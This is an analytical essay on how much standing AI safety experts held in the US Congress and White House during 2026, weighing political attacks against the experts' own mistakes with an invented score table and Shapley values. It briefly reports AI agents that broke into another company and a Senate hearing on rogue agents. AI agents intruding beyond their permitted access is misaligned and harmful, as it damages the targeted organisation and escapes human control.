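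Even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee and had championed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, said on television that he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning", according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). He was already working on a catastrophic-risk bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Such a federal bill could also be used to override state laws, so Cruz may have taken up the experts' subject without accepting their remedies.

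Meetings with lawmakers became easier to get. The pro-safety blogger thezvi quotes a magazine interview in which Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said he used to fight for lawmakers' attention, but when he went to Washington to see one representative, about six came through the room asking questions such as how much time was left.

A Senate subcommittee also held a hearing on rogue AI agents. Its witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo and the heads of two organizations that test AI models, the president of METR and the chief executive of Apollo Research. An observer whom thezvi quotes was impressed that most of the senators already understood terms such as recursive self-improvement, and that they agreed across party lines that the country needed new laws and tougher liability. The observer and thezvi both want such laws, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of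 what the senators will do. The witness list is better evidence, because senators called METR to testify in the same season in which its critics were attacking it.

Attention to AI and attacks on the experts therefore rose together. Johnston's study of the backlash found that every line of attack spiked after the resignation. Johnston also cites polling by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic firm, which found that AI's importance to voters grew as much in one week as in the whole previous year. Even then, the firm's head, David Shor, ranked AI 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime.

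The experts did not get a law. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that the House had four working days left before the election and that Republican leaders showed no sign of treating AI as urgent. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) identified Trump's opposition to regulation as the main obstacle. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the midterms was essentially gone.

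Solender also spoke to a committee's senior Democrat, who said that people who come with extreme predictions like Coxon's usually undermine their own credibility. This is the best evidence of a loss of credibility that opponents didn't cause, since a senior Democrat is unlikely to have adopted Sacks's theory of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". But the same lawmaker thought Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a select committee to study it, partly to save their own staff the work.

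By December the select committee was in doubt for reasons that had nothing to do with anyone's honesty. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. Congress had dozens of AI bills before it by mid-September, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, though some of them would help the industry grow. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), saw openings for bipartisan laws in the new Congress but thought that divided government made their scope and timing uncertain.

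### The White House

The experts have lost the most standing at the White House, and the timing suggests that super PACs did not cause the loss. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on AI oversight and called on Congress to act. Trump rescinded the order soon after returning to office in January 2025, seven months before the super PAC Leading the Future existed.

Donors could have influenced Trump in other ways. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts Andreessen's and Horowitz's political giving for the midterms at $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans' at $50 million. But Trump may not have needed much persuading. Basu argues that he has favoured fast AI development from the start because it suits his instincts: a race with China that America is winning, huge construction projects, a rising stock market and experts telling him no.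 The more his own instincts shaped his position, the less of the experts' lost standing is due to the people who paid for access to him.

The answer also depends on who counts as an opponent. When Trump calls the warnings a hoax, he is both a member of the audience who doesn't believe the experts and an opponent who tells other people not to believe them. His disbelief is the experts' loss of standing at the White House, so it can't also be the cause of that loss, although it may well cause losses among Republican voters and members of Congress.

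In September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later, on 29 September, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on the safety of advanced AI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic signed it days after the memo against effective altruism circulated in the White House.

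Safety experts have long asked for outside auditors, so the White House accepted part of their advice while it was insulting them. The accord came from companies the White House wanted to do business with, and no court can enforce it. It could mean that the advice had more standing than the people who gave it, but it could equally have been an easy way to head off a law. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, told McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, that Trump was still persuadable because "he changes his mind every day".

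### Opponents choose their moments

Where the experts have lost standing, it is hard to tell how much of the loss is due to the attacks and how much to their own mistakes, because the two don't happen independently.

Opponents attack hardest when the experts are doing well, which makes the damage hard to measure. Suppose Coxon's resignation added 15 points to the experts' standing in Congress and the attacks that followed took away 5. Polls would show only a net rise of 10 points from August to September, the month of the heaviest attacks, and a researcher might conclude that attacks help their targets.

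If opponents publicise an expert's failed forecast on the day it fails, her standing drops once, and it is hard to separate what she would have lost anyway from what the publicity added. Her friends will attribute the whole drop to the opponents, while her critics will attribute it to her mistake.

Opponents also base attacks on real mistakes. Schachtel could not have written his article on Humans First if the Center for AI Safety had put its name on the group from the start. Whether the damage is the Center's fault depends on what he would have written instead. If he would have written nothing, the mistake caused everything that followed. But opponents also attacked METR, which had made no comparable mistake, and this suggests that some of them would have found another subject.

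### Dividing a loss of 40 points

An example with invented scores shows what it would take to divide the blame. Suppose researchers could measure a group of experts' standing with Congress in four situations.

| | No opposition | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 70 | 50 |
| Mistakes | 60 | 30 |

The experts have made mistakes and face opposition, so they score 30, which is 40 points less than they could have had. Opposition alone would have lowered their score by 20 points, and mistakes alone by 10. They lose the other 10 points only when both are present, for example because an opponent turns a late disclosure that nobody would otherwise have noticed into a scandal.

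Those last 10 points are hard to assign because the split depends on which cause comes first. If the opposition comes first, it lowers the score from 70 to 50 and the mistakes then lower it to 30, so each accounts for 20 points. If the mistakes come first, they lower the score from 70 to 60 and the opposition then lowers it to 30, so the mistakes account for 10 points and the opposition for 30. Neither order is more correct.

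A common solution is to average the two figures for each cause. The opposition's share is then (20 + 30) / 2 = 25 points and the mistakes' share is (20 + 10) / 2 = 15, which add up to 40. This splits the 10 shared points equally. Economists call these shares Shapley values, after Lloyd Shapley, who devised the method in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation.

Splitting the 10 points equally is a convention about fairness. Someone who holds people responsible for the extra harm they cause by exploiting a mistake could assign all 10 to the opposition, which would then account for 30 points and the mistakes for 10. Someone who thinks professionals should expect hostile scrutiny could assign them to the mistakes, making the split 20 to 20. The measurements are the same in each case, so more data would not settle the argument.

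The averages are also the wrong numbers for deciding what to do. If an expert corrected her mistakes while the opposition remained, her score would rise from 30 to 50, a gain of 20 points rather than the 15 attributed to her mistakes on average. If the opposition vanished and her mistakes remained, she would gain 30. The two gains add up to 50, more than the whole loss, because either change alone would recover the 10 shared points.

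The division also depends heavily on the score for blameless experts under attack, which is very hard to observe. If it were 65 instead of 50 and the other three scores stayed the same, the opposition's share would fall to (5 + 30) / 2 = 17.5 points and the mistakes' share would rise to (35 + 10) / 2 = 22.5. Changing this one unmeasured score would put most of the blame on the experts instead of the opponents. The other scores are also uncertain for AI safety experts, because there was hardly a time when they had neither mistakes nor opponents. The FTX scandal came in 2022, and tech companies were lobbying hard against SB 1047 in 2024.

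Three comparisons could help to fill in the missing scores, though each has serious problems.

### Britain and the European Union

Many of the same experts speak to governments outside the United States, where there are fewer paid attacks. British law limits what outside groups may spend on elections, and Britain has no equivalent of Leading the Future.

Britain chose Bengio in 2023 to lead an international scientific report on AI safety, and it set up a government institute to test AI models. The EU had him and other independent academics chair the groups that drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. That summer, officials in Washington were preparing to override state laws that were less demanding than the code. This comparison suggests that much of the experts' lack of standing at the White House is due to something peculiar to the United States.

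But the president might be what makes the United States different. Under Biden in 2023, the American government also took the warnings seriously and set up its own institute, so the United States and Britain diverged when Trump took office. Public opinion was also similar in the two countries. In a 2023 study by the accounting firm KPMG, reported by Axios, 49 percent of Americans and 45 percent of Britons were confident that their government could regulate AI. There seem to be no later figures showing whether opinion in the two countries has since diverged.

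Economic interest is a second confounder, because it can lead a government to resist strict rules without thinking any less of experts such as Bengio. The companies with most to lose from such rules are mostly American, and so are the jobs, tax revenue and share prices that depend on them. European governments have behaved more like Washington when they had an AI industry to protect. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, partly to help start-ups such as the French company Mistral.

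The British government also became less interested in AI safety, although there was no campaign against "doomers" in Britain. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards crime and national security. It may have wanted to please Trump, in which case American opposition influenced British policy indirectly.

Even in California, where the industry is strongest, heavy lobbying evidently hasn't stopped the government from taking some of the experts' advice. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but he has since signed SB 53 and, in the week of Coxon's resignation, the first state law on how independent auditors should evaluate AI products. OpenAI supported the auditing law, though, so Newsom was not defying the whole industry when he signed it.

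### Careful and bold experts under the same attacks

If the experts' own conduct explained most of their standing, careful experts should do clearly better than bold ones when both are attacked. The autumn of 2026 is a rough test of this.

METR publishes its tests and makes few predictions, while Kokotajlo is best known for a forecast, *AI 2027*. Both had critics on the right that September, and senators invited both to the same hearing. The title of Soares's book expresses no uncertainty, yet members of Congress crowded into his meeting. According to thezvi, the book had convinced Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, before either the breach or the resignation. Coxon influenced more lawmakers in a week than METR's reports had in years, although he had no documents to show.

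On this evidence, Congress did not reward caution much, at least with its attention, which weakens the claim that overconfidence is what holds the experts back. The anonymous Democrat shows that some lawmakers do penalise overconfidence. There may be more of them than it appears, because after a thread gets millions of views, it takes more courage to tell a reporter that its author is wrong than to ask for urgent action.

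However, lawmakers can give experts attention without trusting them. A committee may invite a forecaster to make a hearing lively and an evaluator to make it rigorous, then rely only on the evaluator when it drafts a bill. The bills lawmakers proposed in July asked for independent audits and incident reports, which are closer to METR's work than to Soares's call for a halt. Sanders and Casar's plan to ban superintelligence is an exception, and nobody expects Trump to sign it.

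Opponents didn't treat everyone the same either. METR drew heavy criticism mainly after Amodei called for slowing AI development, but Coxon drew it at once. By 10 September the conservative site Townhall was saying that his story had become more complicated (Bolt, 2026, *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*). If opponents spend most effort on the people they find most threatening, an expert's standing under attack reflects how persuasive she was beforehand as well as how carefully she behaved.

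Some suspicion has little to do with the experts' conduct or a campaign against them. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), in the left-wing *American Prospect*, suggests that the rate at which Anthropic and OpenAI are burning through investment could be the real reason their leaders want a slowdown. That theory fits Amodei better than Coxon, who gave up his shares. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists say about AI safety is "bullshit". People with investments to protect can reach that view without being influenced by Sacks.

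At the White House, conduct seems to have made even less difference. An official dismissed Amodei for being odd, and the administration's posts treated effective altruists as one group whatever they had said or done. For this audience, the table's top and bottom rows may be almost the same.

### Before and after August 2025

The opposition's resources jumped in August 2025, when Leading the Future launched. If those resources had sharply lowered the experts' standing, some measure of it should have fallen in the following months.

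The best period to examine is from the launch to the end of June 2026, because the super PACs were spending heavily and the Hugging Face breach had not yet happened. Congress again declined to override state laws, and New York's governor signed a weakened RAISE Act. More voters were worried about AI in December 2025 than two years earlier, and members of both parties were drafting rules by the spring. Apart from Bores's defeat, none of this looks like a collapse in the experts' standing.

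The opposition may have damaged the experts' standing even though that standing did not fall. In those months AI systems improved quickly, companies blamed AI for layoffs, and residents organised against data centres. These events could have raised the experts' standing and hidden the damage. To detect it, a researcher would need an audience that lived through the same events without the attacks, and no such audience exists in the United States.

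August 2025 is also an imprecise starting point, because the companies' lobbying began earlier and the attacks by Sacks and Trump came later. A comparison based on the launch date would miss the messages most likely to damage a scientist's reputation.

The incidents of 2026 make the later months almost useless for estimating the opponents' effect. The experts' standing in Congress rose after July, but OpenAI's agents had broken into another company and Anthropic's own staff had said their work might kill everyone. After that, lawmakers would almost certainly have wanted to talk to people who had predicted something of the kind. Those events could have hidden either a large or a small effect of the opposition.

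We can roughly guess the attacks' effect on public opinion from the gap between the parties. If the attacks caused the whole 16-point gap over the risk of extinction in the October poll, and Republicans are about a third of adults, then without the attacks about 38 percent of Americans would have seen a high risk instead of 33. This overstates the effect on Republicans if, as is likely, party loyalty would have caused some of the gap anyway. The estimate also leaves out any effect on independents and Democrats, and it covers belief in the danger, not trust in the people who warn of it.

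Five points would matter little in a national poll, but they would all come from Republican voters, and no AI bill can pass the Senate without some Republican support.
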